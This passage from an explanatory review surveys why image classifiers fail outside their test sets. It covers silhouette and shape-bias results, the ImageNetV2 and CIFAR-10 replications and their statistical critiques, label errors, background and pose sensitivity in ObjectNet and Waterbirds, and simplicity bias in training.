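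The networks consistently did worse than people when given only silhouettes, and none matched the human pattern of successes and failures across all conditions. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), one error was a cat classified as a crossword puzzle.

This is compatible with the high shape bias of the largest models. Shape bias is the proportion of shape choices among a network's shape and texture choices, whereas a silhouette test measures how many silhouettes the network identifies correctly. A network could choose shape over texture every time and still recognise fewer silhouettes than a person.

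In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues also found that their networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and worse still on line drawings. These results are hard to interpret because the networks had trained on photographs, and networks tend to do badly on pictures that look very different from their training data. People, by contrast, have seen silhouettes on road signs and in picture books. Geirhos and colleagues turned to images with conflicting cues partly to avoid this problem, and the two kinds of test have opposite weaknesses.

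A silhouette also leaves out many shape cues. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) points out that inner contours, shading and shadows also convey shape, especially when an object appears from an unusual angle. The paper still describes networks as more inclined towards texture than people are.

Südostschweiz attributes the networks' weakness to a fundamentally different way of working, but a performance gap cannot establish that because it could also come from the networks' training data. Some evidence on this question comes from research on a related ability, joining separate fragments into a contour. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, showed 50 people and more than 1,000 models pictures of everyday objects broken into fragments. People recognised the objects well even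 when few of the contours were left, while most of the models barely did better than guessing.

People also did better with fragments that followed the direction of the contour than with fragments that had no direction. Models that shared this tendency were better at the task, and the tendency was stronger in models trained on larger datasets. When Lonnqvist and colleagues trained models to join up contours, the models developed a high shape bias. The researchers suggest that models may learn to join up contours if they are trained on enough data.

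Kayyam's *CNNs Don't See Shape* (2026) argues that texture bias is rooted in the design of convolutional networks that process an image in a single forward pass, and that neither more data nor augmentation will fix it. As a claim about which cues networks prefer, this conflicts with evidence that Stylized-ImageNet and Hermann and colleagues' augmentations each made ResNet-50 favour shape without changing its design. It is more plausible as a claim about how well such networks combine distant parts of an image, which shape bias does not measure. Even there, the link between contour integration and the size of the training data gives some reason for doubt.

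Vision-language models have had trouble with shape too. In *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), models had to find the picture with the same flat shape as an example. When the shape's texture and orientation both changed, every model scored below 80%, while people scored close to 100%.

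## Accuracy drops on rebuilt ImageNet test sets

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested networks on ordinary new photographs collected in the same way as the old ones, unlike silhouettes and shuffled photographs, which look very different from the training pictures. They worried about overfitting to the test images. For almost ten years, researchers had tried out ideas on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets and kept whatever raised the score. The networks did not train on those images, but the researchers' choices could still have fitted the best models to them.

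### Repeating the collection

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks. Its makers took them from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million search-engine results for about 75,000 nouns, and paid students to pick out suitable ones. Recht and colleagues traced the pictures back to their nouns and drew new ones from the same nouns in the same proportions. The proportions matter because the most common noun in the aeroplane class is "stealth bomber". One researcher selected pictures as the students had, and another checked the selections as the original researchers had. The team ran no classifier on the new pictures until they had collected all 2,000.

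The new ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, has ten pictures for each of the 1,000 classes. The pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr and were uploaded in roughly the same period as the originals. Online workers looked at grids of 48 candidate pictures and selected those that showed a given class, with at least ten workers judging each picture.

Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

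| Benchmark | Model | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | best network | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (best network) | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors (not a deep network) | 35.1% | 24.1% |

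With five guesses per picture, the best score fell from 96% on the original ImageNet test set to 90% on the rebuilt one, a loss equal to about five years of progress. The Fisher vector classifier, the older design that had relied on the horse tag, also dropped, by 11 points, so the weakness is not limited to deep learning.

### Three possible causes

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Let S be the original test set and D the full range of pictures that the original procedure could have produced. S′ and D′ are the same things for the new procedure, and A is a model's accuracy on each. Then

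A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the accuracy a model gained because researchers tuned it on those particular test images. The second is the distribution gap, which comes from differences between the two procedures. The third is the generalisation gap, which comes from chance in which pictures ended up in the new set. With 10,000 pictures, chance should change a score by no more than about one point either way, so it cannot explain a drop of 11 points.

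To separate the other two, Recht and colleagues compared models of different ages. Later models had more opportunity to benefit from tuning on the old images. If that tuning had inflated their scores, much of their lead over earlier models should have disappeared on the new images. The rankings hardly changed, however. AlexNet came 64th on both ImageNet tests and ResNet-152 came 21st on both. The scores also lay close to a straight line:

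new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

By this formula, a model that scored 60% on the old test gets 46.4% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% gets 68.6%, so a 20-point lead grows to 22.2 points. On CIFAR-10 the slope was steeper, at 1.69. Later researchers used linear fits like these to define effective robustness, a model's accuracy on a shifted test beyond what its score on the standard test predicts.

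Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this test would miss overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount. Such overfitting seems unlikely, because AlexNet's accuracy fell more than that of the best 2018 model, even though AlexNet dates from 2012, when researchers had had little time to tune anything on these images.

They also suggest a simple model that would produce such a line. Suppose that each picture has a difficulty t and each classifier a skill s, and that the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − t). Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50% and 1 into 84%. If the difficulties are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², then

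accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

Making the pictures harder on average raises μ, which subtracts the same amount inside the outer brackets for every classifier. Subtracting 0.34 turns AlexNet's 56.5% into 43.0% and PNASNet's 82.9% into 72.9%, both within about a point of their real scores. AlexNet loses 13.5 points and PNASNet only 10, although the increase in difficulty is the same for both. A uniformly harder test would therefore produce a slope above 1 at these levels of accuracy, so the slope does not show that better models cope better with a change of data, as Recht and colleagues suggest it does. The close fit does, however, make it unlikely that overfitting grew much over the years.

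Memorised training images explain little of the drop either. About 8% of the original CIFAR-10 test pictures were near-duplicates of training pictures, and networks got almost all of these right. For a network that scored 93%, its accuracy a on the other pictures follows from

0.93 = 0.92 × a + 0.08 × 1.00

which gives a = 92.4%. The duplicates had thus added 0.6 points, while networks at this level lost 8 or 9 on the new set.

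The rankings also hold beyond these two rebuilt tests. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that researchers retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images made to differ from ImageNet as much as possible, and found the same ranking. But accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar datasets.

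### How many annotators accept the label

That left the distribution gap as the likely cause, and Recht and colleagues found that it mattered a great deal how the test sets differed in selection frequency, their term for the share of workers who select a picture as showing its class. A picture that every worker selects usually shows the object clearly, while one that only half select may be confusing. The team made three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of Flickr photographs and removed any wrongly labelled pictures they found.

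| How they chose pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| to match the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| at random from those with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| the highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Accuracy therefore varied by about 14 points depending on how strictly the researchers chose among correctly labelled pictures. The gap between the best and worst convolutional networks published after AlexNet is about as large. If the researchers had published only the third version, the reported result would have been that networks do slightly better on new images.

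The first version is the one people usually mean by ImageNetV2. It produced the largest drop, even though its pictures had a slightly higher average selection frequency than the original ones, which averaged 0.71, and so should have been no harder.

### Matching on noisy readings

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of this drop to how Recht and colleagues matched the new pictures to the originals. They had sorted pictures into bins by selection frequency. If 40% of the original goldfish pictures fell between 0.6 and 0.8, they took four of their ten new goldfish pictures from the same bin. But the selections of ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often workers in general would select a picture.

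Engstrom and colleagues use coins to explain the problem. Suppose one pile contains rigged coins that always land heads, and another contains fair coins. To match the piles, someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads every time, about one in a thousand. These fair coins now have the same record as the rigged ones, but they will land heads only about half the time on later flips.

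The Flickr pool contained many poor pictures, so a Flickr picture that seven out of ten workers selected was often a worse picture whose selection rate was high by chance. ImageNet's makers had already filtered out most of the poor pictures, so chance was less likely to explain the same rate for an ImageNet picture. Matching pictures from the two sources by selection rate therefore made the new test set harder than the old one.

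A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Assume that true selection frequencies in the unfiltered pool follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, with parameters a and b, and that those in ImageNet follow one with parameters a + 1 and b. If n workers judge each picture, the matched set is a mixture:

share that behaves like ImageNet = n / (n + a + b)

share that behaves like the unfiltered pool = (a + b) / (n + a + b)

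With ten workers and both parameters equal to 2, the shares are 10/14 (71%) and 4/14 (29%). The average true selection frequency is 50% in the pool and 60% in ImageNet, so the new set averages 0.71 × 60 + 0.29 × 50, or about 57%. With 40 workers, the pool's share falls to 4/44 (9%), and it stays above zero for any number of workers.

These parameters are only illustrative, so Engstrom and colleagues measured the real effect by having 40 workers judge each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. Both figures are higher than Recht and colleagues' readings, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid more and admitted only workers with good records. The order also reversed, as Recht and colleagues had measured a higher frequency for the new pictures. Recht and colleagues' readings show the same bias. When Engstrom and colleagues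 repeated the matching with five workers per picture instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 percentage points.

They then estimated what the drop would have been if the true selection frequencies had matched. Reweighting the new pictures by the 40-worker readings reduced the drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Because even 40 readings are noisy, they also tried two statistical corrections, which gave 4.6 and 3.6 points. They prefer the second estimate, which leaves 3.6 ± 1.5 points unexplained.

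The correction also lowered the slope of the line to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09. Later models' gains still carried over in full, which is evidence against growing overfitting, though weaker than before the correction. Overfitting could account for some of the remaining 3.6 points, but other explanations are possible. For instance, ImageNet's workers and, years later, the replication's workers had both approved the original images, but only the replication's workers had approved the new ones.

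CIFAR-10.2, a second rebuild of CIFAR-10, used different annotators. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) attributes the shift in both rebuilds to changes in how people filtered the pictures.

### Relabelling the original pictures

The labels are another source of error. ImageNet gives each picture a single label, usually the search term that found it, even if the picture shows several objects. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, had workers judge up to eight candidate labels at a time and accept as many as applied. The original labels were right for only 90.0% of the pictures when checked against the new ones. Two recent networks, Noisy Student and BiT-L, scored about 90.5% on the same check, slightly more than the original labels used to grade them.

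Accuracy gains on the old labels had also become a poorer guide to gains on the new ones. Each point gained on the old labels went with a gain of 0.86 points on the new labels among the less accurate half of the models, but 0.51 points among the more accurate half.

Beyer and colleagues found that networks had learned the biases of the labelling procedure. More than three quarters of the pictures that show a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that recognised everything in the pictures labelled "desktop computer" and named one object at random would match the original label 29.9% of the time. Noisy Student matched it 71.1% of the time. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since a picture found by searching for desktop computers may show the computer more prominently than the desk. Still, it is the best evidence here of a dataset artifact. ImageNetV2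 could not have exposed it, because Recht and colleagues copied the labelling procedure, so a network that had learned its biases would benefit on both tests.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, reviewed all 50,000 of ImageNet's original test pictures and judged about 12% of the labels wrong. They compared EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, with OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.4. On single-class pictures whose original label was right, EVA-02 scored 96.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 80.9%. Where the original label was wrong, EVA-02 scored 35.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 46.1%. These pictures are hard for both models, but difficulty alone would not reverse their order, so EVA-02 had probably learned some of ImageNet's labelling mistakes.

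Volkov and colleagues also estimate that at least 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 pictures have wrong labels. They counted how often two strong models agreed with each other but not with the label, and subtracted the rate at which the same models were jointly wrong on the original pictures. This assumes the models are equally reliable on both sets. If the new pictures are harder, some of the supposed label errors are model errors.

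### How people score on both sets

Lower selection frequencies explain why networks were less accurate on the new pictures, but people might be less accurate on them too. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five of its authors. These five trained on other ImageNet pictures, wrote a guide to telling similar classes apart, and labelled 1,000 pictures from each test set in random order. People and networks both got credit for any label that reviewers judged correct.

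| | Original ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| FixRes (trained on a billion Instagram images) | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% |

No person's score changed by more than a point, while every network lost between 5 and slightly more than 8 points. The labels behind these scores had been checked, so label errors cannot explain the networks' drop. The people's scores also had room to fall, since Person A did worse than AdvProp on the original pictures and better on the new ones.

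Persons A, B and C had seen the test pictures and their labels while preparing the experiment, at least six months earlier. But D and E had not, and their scores were just as stable. A more serious limitation is that the five were highly motivated experts who could take as long as they liked, and spent up to 40 minutes on one picture. Their median labelling time was within a minute for 756 of the original pictures but only 714 of the new ones, so they may have made up for some extra difficulty by taking longer, whereas a network spends the same time on every picture. Even on the quickly labelled pictures, FixRes fell from 96.2% to 92.3%.

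A smaller experiment by Recht and colleagues on CIFAR-10 gave a similar result. Nine graduate students labelled the pictures that were hardest for networks in each test set. On average, their accuracy was 0.8 percentage points higher on the new pictures, but there were only 115 of these.

The comparison also undermines earlier claims that networks had overtaken people on ImageNet. Those claims began in 2015, when the best networks were still 3 to 9 points behind Shankar and colleagues' five labellers. The labellers made most of their mistakes on animals, especially the 118 breeds of dog. On the 590 object classes, the best labeller scored over 99% on both tests, while FixRes scored 95.0% on the original pictures and 89.1% on the new ones.

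### Difficulty and shortcuts

The networks were thus more sensitive than trained people to a small change in how difficult the pictures were. This does not show that they were using shortcuts, because Recht and colleagues tried to preserve every regularity that a shortcut could exploit by using the same sources, search terms and instructions. A network that recognised boats only by the water around them could still do well on ImageNetV2, since most of the new photographs of boats also show water, while one that recognised hulls could lose points if more of the hulls were small or partly hidden.

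Recht and colleagues looked for a systematic difference between the old and new CIFAR-10 pictures and found none. Networks trained to tell the two sets apart were right at most 53.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding about 1,000 of the new pictures to a network's training data raised its accuracy on the rest only slightly, from 84.9% to 85.1–85.4%. By contrast, extra examples had raised BERT's score on some kinds of HANS item from near zero to 100%, because they contradicted a particular rule it had learned. The CIFAR-10 checks used few pictures, so they could have missed a subtle cue.

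Shortcuts could still account for part of the drop. Workers may be less likely to select a picture when the object appears in an unusual pose or setting, and a network that relies on typical surroundings would fail on those pictures. Recht and colleagues listed unusual poses, small objects and photo filters as possible reasons for the difficulty, but did not establish which mattered. To find out whether a network depends on an object's usual background or angle, researchers have to change these deliberately, as the makers of the ObjectNet test did.

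## Objects on unfamiliar backgrounds and at unfamiliar angles

ImageNetV2 still showed objects in their usual surroundings, which a network can use as a cue. The best-known example of what can happen without that cue comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial image tagger on three photographs of cows. For cows in an alpine pasture, the tagger's top five labels included "cow", with 99% confidence. For a photograph taken on a beach, they included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. For another taken by the sea, the closest label was "mammal".

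The three photographs illustrate the problem but are too few to measure it. *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* (Borji, 2021) also misdescribes the example, citing it for a model trained on cows in grass and camels in sand, though Beery and colleagues trained no such model.

Beery and colleagues ran their experiment on photographs from camera traps, fixed cameras that photograph passing wildlife. The background at each site hardly changes, and each site has its own mix of species, so the site is a clue to the animal, much as the hospital was a clue to pneumonia. They trained a network on photographs taken on even-numbered days at ten sites in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19.1% of the animals photographed at the same sites on odd-numbered days, and 41.0% of those at nine new sites in the same region.

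Cropping the photographs to the animal, which removes most of the background, reduced the error rate to 8.1% at the old sites and 19.6% at the new ones. The gap between old and new sites halved, from 22 points to 11, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at the new sites, so the background cannot be the only cause. Lighting and camera type also differ between sites, and photographs taken a day apart at one site may show the same individual animal.

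Beery and colleagues concluded that current systems were "glorified pattern-matching machines, rather than intelligent visual learners". But the network correctly classified about 80% of the cropped animals at new sites, so it had learned a good deal about the animals themselves. Researchers still use these photographs to test wildlife recognition across regions, as in *WildIng* (2026).

### Swapping the background

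Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of the background alone in *Noise or Signal* by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. They used nine broad classes, such as dogs, fish and vehicles, so random guessing gives 11% accuracy. The table shows the results for two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on the nine classes.

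| Test pictures | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

Each network's accuracy fell by about 20 points from the first row to the third, but the ImageNet network lost 14 of those points when the new background came from the right class, probably in part because cutting and pasting leaves visible flaws. The drop from the second row to the third is a better measure of reliance on the background. It was 6 points for the ImageNet network and 14 for the other. Across all the networks tested, it was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 after training on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why the ImageNet networks relied on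 backgrounds less.

Xiao and colleagues also report that for 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network name the background's class instead of the object's. Like AddSent, which picks the most damaging decoy, this figure uses the worst of many attempts. The most misleading insect background fooled the network on 52% of the objects that were not insects. The paper also reports that a network needed the background to classify about 35% of the pictures correctly. This figure counts every picture that the network classified correctly in the original but not with a random background, so it includes errors caused by the cutting and pasting.

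More accurate networks were better at classifying backgrounds alone, but wrong backgrounds misled them less. Training on objects with random backgrounds raised accuracy on such pictures by 17.3 points and cut accuracy on backgrounds alone to about 15%. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs, where the background is useful evidence. People use backgrounds too, especially when an object is blurred. Researchers use cut-and-paste pictures to deliberately create a background shortcut in training data, as in the Waterbirds dataset.

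Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, varied how unrelated the object and background were. They erased the object from each of 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the hole, and inserted objects from other classes. To measure how far apart two classes i and j are, they used the lists of weights, uᵢ and uⱼ, with which a trained classifier scores them:

distance(i, j) = 1 − cos(uᵢ, uⱼ)

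The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so similar classes have a distance near 0. Bersch and colleagues put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and then averaged them.

All 35 models tested, including CLIP, became less accurate as the distance grew, scoring 9 to 19 points lower on the least related pairs than on the most closely related ones. Natural scenes caused most of the decline, but accuracy rose with distance for some scenes of human environments. The curve changed when the researchers measured distance with a dictionary-like hierarchy of concepts, so the result concerns what image classifiers treat as similar, not relatedness in general.

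One model got some pictures wrong even though many of their patches, examined separately, indicated the right object. A simple rule using this patch information raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points. But most of the extra errors at greater distances came from pictures in which few patches indicated the object, so the model had usually failed to recognise it at all.

### Photographs taken to order

Pasted pictures look artificial, so Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) had people photograph real objects in unusual arrangements for *ObjectNet*. *This object-recognition dataset stumped the world's best computer vision models* (2019), an account from CBMM, the MIT research centre where some of the team worked, lists three biases the researchers wanted to remove: objects seen head-on, in iconic positions, and in predictable settings, such as plates in a kitchen.

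An app gave each worker the name of a household object, without a picture that might influence which one they chose. It then randomly assigned one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. An animated box with labelled faces showed how to turn the object, and stayed on the phone's screen while the worker lined up the photograph. The 5,982 workers took 95,824 photographs, and the team kept 50,000. The team discarded many because the worker had photographed a picture on a screen instead of a real object.

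ObjectNet's photographs cover 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. The dataset has no training set, and its licence forbids using the images to tune a model. Each image has a one-pixel red border, which makes copies easier to find in other datasets.

Barbu and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet (2018). On the classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, the networks' accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet. Newer networks did better on both tests, but the gap did not close. CBMM describes a fall from 97% to 50–55%. Those figures must count a picture as correct if any of five guesses is right, since PNASNet got only about 83% of ImageNet right with one guess.

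The drop on ImageNetV2 was 11 to 14 points. Recht and colleagues had tried to keep ImageNet's regularities, whereas ObjectNet was designed to remove three of them. A network that associates plates with kitchens gains no advantage from this on ObjectNet, because plates are about equally common in every room. Some regularities remain, because workers held certain objects more often than others and some objects are hard to balance in odd positions.

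Knowing which cues ObjectNet lacks is not enough to determine how much each absence contributed to the drop. The pictures also differ from ImageNet's in ways that nobody randomised. Workers took them at home with their phones, whereas many of ImageNet's are photographs that people chose to share online.

Barbu and colleagues tried to separate the causes by comparing conditions within ObjectNet. For each class, they ranked the rooms by ResNet-152's accuracy, then averaged the scores at each rank across all classes. Average accuracy was about 15 points higher in the top-ranked room than in the bottom-ranked one. The gap was also about 15 points for camera angle and about 20 for rotation. They argued that these gaps explain much of the poor performance, because a network unaffected by the room would score about the same at every rank.

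That argument overlooks chance. Even if the room made no difference, one room would come out best in each class and another worst. The shared classes have about 164 photographs each, or 41 per room. If ResNet-152 recognised 29% of a class's photographs in every room (its average on the shared classes), the standard error of its score for one room would be

√(0.29 × 0.71 / 41) = 0.071, or 7.1 points

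By chance alone, the highest of four such scores would exceed the lowest by about 2.06 standard errors on average, or 15 points. The expected gap is smaller for classes the network almost never recognises, so chance may not explain all of the reported difference between rooms, but it could explain most of it. The same calculation gives an expected gap of about 10 points for the three camera angles.

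Barbu and colleagues made one exception to their rule and retrained ResNet-152's last layer on ObjectNet pictures of the shared classes. Accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight pictures per class, 45% with 16 and 50% with 64. They call this a small gain, because eight pictures per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points on average across 11 other datasets. The comparison is loose, since a network has more to gain from its first examples of classes it has never learned. Retraining only the last layer changes how a network combines the features it already has, and even with 64 pictures per class, the network still misclassified half of the pictures.

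### Several objects in one picture

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that Barbu and colleagues had given the networks a harder task than ImageNet's. ImageNet photographs often show one object close up, while many ObjectNet photographs show several objects, only one of which counts as the right answer. A network that correctly names a table behind the target chair gets no credit. Allowing five guesses helps, but a cluttered room may contain more than five objects.

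Borji drew a box around the target in all 18,574 pictures of the shared classes and gave the networks only the part inside the box. Their accuracy was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported for the whole pictures. When Borji ran the whole pictures through his own code, the networks did worse than in the original study. Compared with those results, cropping raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points. He suggests that the original team had processed the images in a way that helped the networks. For bananas, accuracy rose from 26.9% to 70.3%.

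Borji calculates that even if cropping added 30 points to Barbu and colleagues' best results, they would still be at least 15 points below those on ImageNet. He also found wrong labels, objects mostly hidden by the hand holding them, and pictures that he thought people would struggle to recognise.

Cropping removes competing objects, but it also removes the background and makes the target larger, so it does not show why the networks failed on the whole pictures. The gain of 10 to 15 points cannot all be attributed to unfair marking, because some of it may come from removing a misleading background.

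Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found in *ImageNet-Hard* that framing affects accuracy even without boxes. ObjectNet's targets tend to be near the centre, and enlarging the middle of each picture improved the accuracy of nearly all the models tested. ResNet-50 recognised 36.2% of the objects with standard framing and 69.6% when success on any of 36 different crops counted, though random guessing could reach 32% by that second measure. CLIP scored 66.3% with standard framing.

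### How people do

Barbu and colleagues reported that seven people scored about 95% on ObjectNet. Borji pointed out that these people named the objects in a scene, which is a different task from identifying one isolated object.

*How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023), a later study by members of the ObjectNet team, gives a fairer comparison. It used pictures of 50 kinds of household object from ImageNet and ObjectNet, all cropped to the target. Viewers saw each picture for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, followed by a patterned image to interrupt further visual processing, and then chose from 50 names. The researchers collected 200,382 answers on 4,771 pictures, and rated a picture as harder if people needed longer to recognise it.

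People did about equally well on the two datasets, and the mix of easy and hard pictures was nearly the same. Most models did worse on ObjectNet, and the gap widened on the pictures that people found hard. In the laboratory, people given 10 seconds were nearly perfect even on the hard pictures. CLIP came closest to the human pattern. Borji's objection cannot explain the remaining gap, because the pictures contained little clutter. General difficulty cannot explain it either, because people would then have done worse on ObjectNet too.

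The study does not show whether the cause is unusual angles, backgrounds still visible in the crop, or unfamiliar examples of an object. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) isolated the angle by using 3D models of 51 objects, rendered without a background. People and networks chose between two names for each picture, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

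| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |

The drop of more than 30 points for the networks exaggerates the problem, because nearly half of the rotated pictures were ones that another network, EfficientNet, had got wrong. In an earlier study, EfficientNet had failed on only 14.5% of random poses. The five networks scored 80.0% on the poses that EfficientNet recognised and 54.2% on the others. If we weight these scores by how often EfficientNet failed in the earlier study, their average is

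0.855 × 80.0 + 0.145 × 54.2 = 76%

People with unlimited time were nearly perfect on both kinds of pose, so the networks still had a real weakness with unusual angles.

With only 40 milliseconds to view each picture, people scored about as low as the networks but made different mistakes. The networks tended to fail on the same pictures as each other. All five networks mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people recognised it from its overall structure.

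Not every model had this weakness. Among general-purpose 2024 models that accept both pictures and text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.5% on the rotated objects and GPT-4o 84.8%, but Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%, about the same as people with unlimited time. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that such models may be able to reconsider the picture in light of the two names, as people can, or may have been trained on different kinds of data.

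## Why training favours shortcuts

Networks learn cues such as backgrounds and hospital markers because of what training rewards. An engineer supplies n examples, each an input xᵢ with its correct label yᵢ, and a loss ℓ, a number that grows as the network's answer gets further from the label. Training adjusts the weights to find a rule f with a low average loss:

average loss = (1/n) × [ ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

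This formula does not distinguish the feature the engineer has in mind from any other feature that predicts the label. The labels add little information because a label names a class without describing it, as Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*.

### A rule that ignores the bird

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to study this problem. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, and a network must tell waterbirds from landbirds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), the waterbirds include pelicans and puffins, and the backgrounds show either oceans and lakes or forests. In the training data, 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the exact numbers:

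| | Training pictures | Test pictures | Rule "water means waterbird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | right |

A rule that looks only at the background classifies (3,498 + 1,057) / 4,795 = 95% of the training pictures correctly, and it would do equally well on a standard test set. It gets 50% on the balanced test set and 0% on the mismatched birds. Once a network has learned this rule, learning about birds can raise its training accuracy by at most five points. Misclassifying all 56 waterbirds on land lowers training accuracy by only 1.2 points.

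Real networks do not follow the rule this strictly. Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 scored 97.3% on average, with the test groups weighted as in training, and 60.0% on the worst of the four groups. A network that used only the background would have scored zero on that group, so the 60.0% counts against the claim in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) that performance "inevitably" collapses when shortcuts vanish.

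The network does seem to learn the background first. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but accuracy on the worst group was only 6.7%. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) finds the same order in a simplified model, where the network learns a spurious feature first if it is common and strong enough. After full training, the ResNet-50 classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so there was almost no average loss left to reduce. It may have memorised some of those 56 pictures instead of learning what waterbirds look like.

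Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks with a different formula, which minimised the highest of the four groups' average losses. With early stopping, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 6.7% to 86.0% and lowered average accuracy by less than a percentage point. But someone first had to suspect the background and record it for every training picture, which supplied information that the ordinary formula lacks. Gowda and colleagues got a much smaller gain when they used a language model's representations of class descriptions to guide training. Their network's accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 12.5% to 18.2%.

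### Simple features crowd out complex ones

Suppose a network has to tell white swans from bears. Colour works except for polar bears, while shape works for nearly all the animals but is harder to compute. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) use this example in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* to introduce simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple rules. They count a feature as simpler if the boundary that best separates the classes using that feature needs fewer straight pieces.

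In one experiment, researchers stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph of a vehicle. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half could be used to predict the label. GoogLeNet could classify the vehicles alone with 95.4% accuracy. But GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and two other networks trained on the stacked pictures all scored 100% by using only the digit. Replacing the vehicles with random ones had essentially no effect on their outputs, whereas replacing the digits made the outputs useless.

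Shah and colleagues got the same result with artificial data in which the complex features predicted the class perfectly. Each complex feature was a number line divided into alternating bands for the two classes, so a network had to find several boundaries to use it. Networks still relied on one simple feature, which needed a single boundary, instead of 249 complex ones.

Simplicity bias can even lower the score on a standard test. Shah and colleagues made the simple feature noisy, so that a network using it alone could reach at most 95% accuracy, and divided each complex feature into seven bands. Small networks scored 100% when trained on the complex features alone. With the noisy feature added, they scored about 95%, because they relied on it and ignored the complex features.

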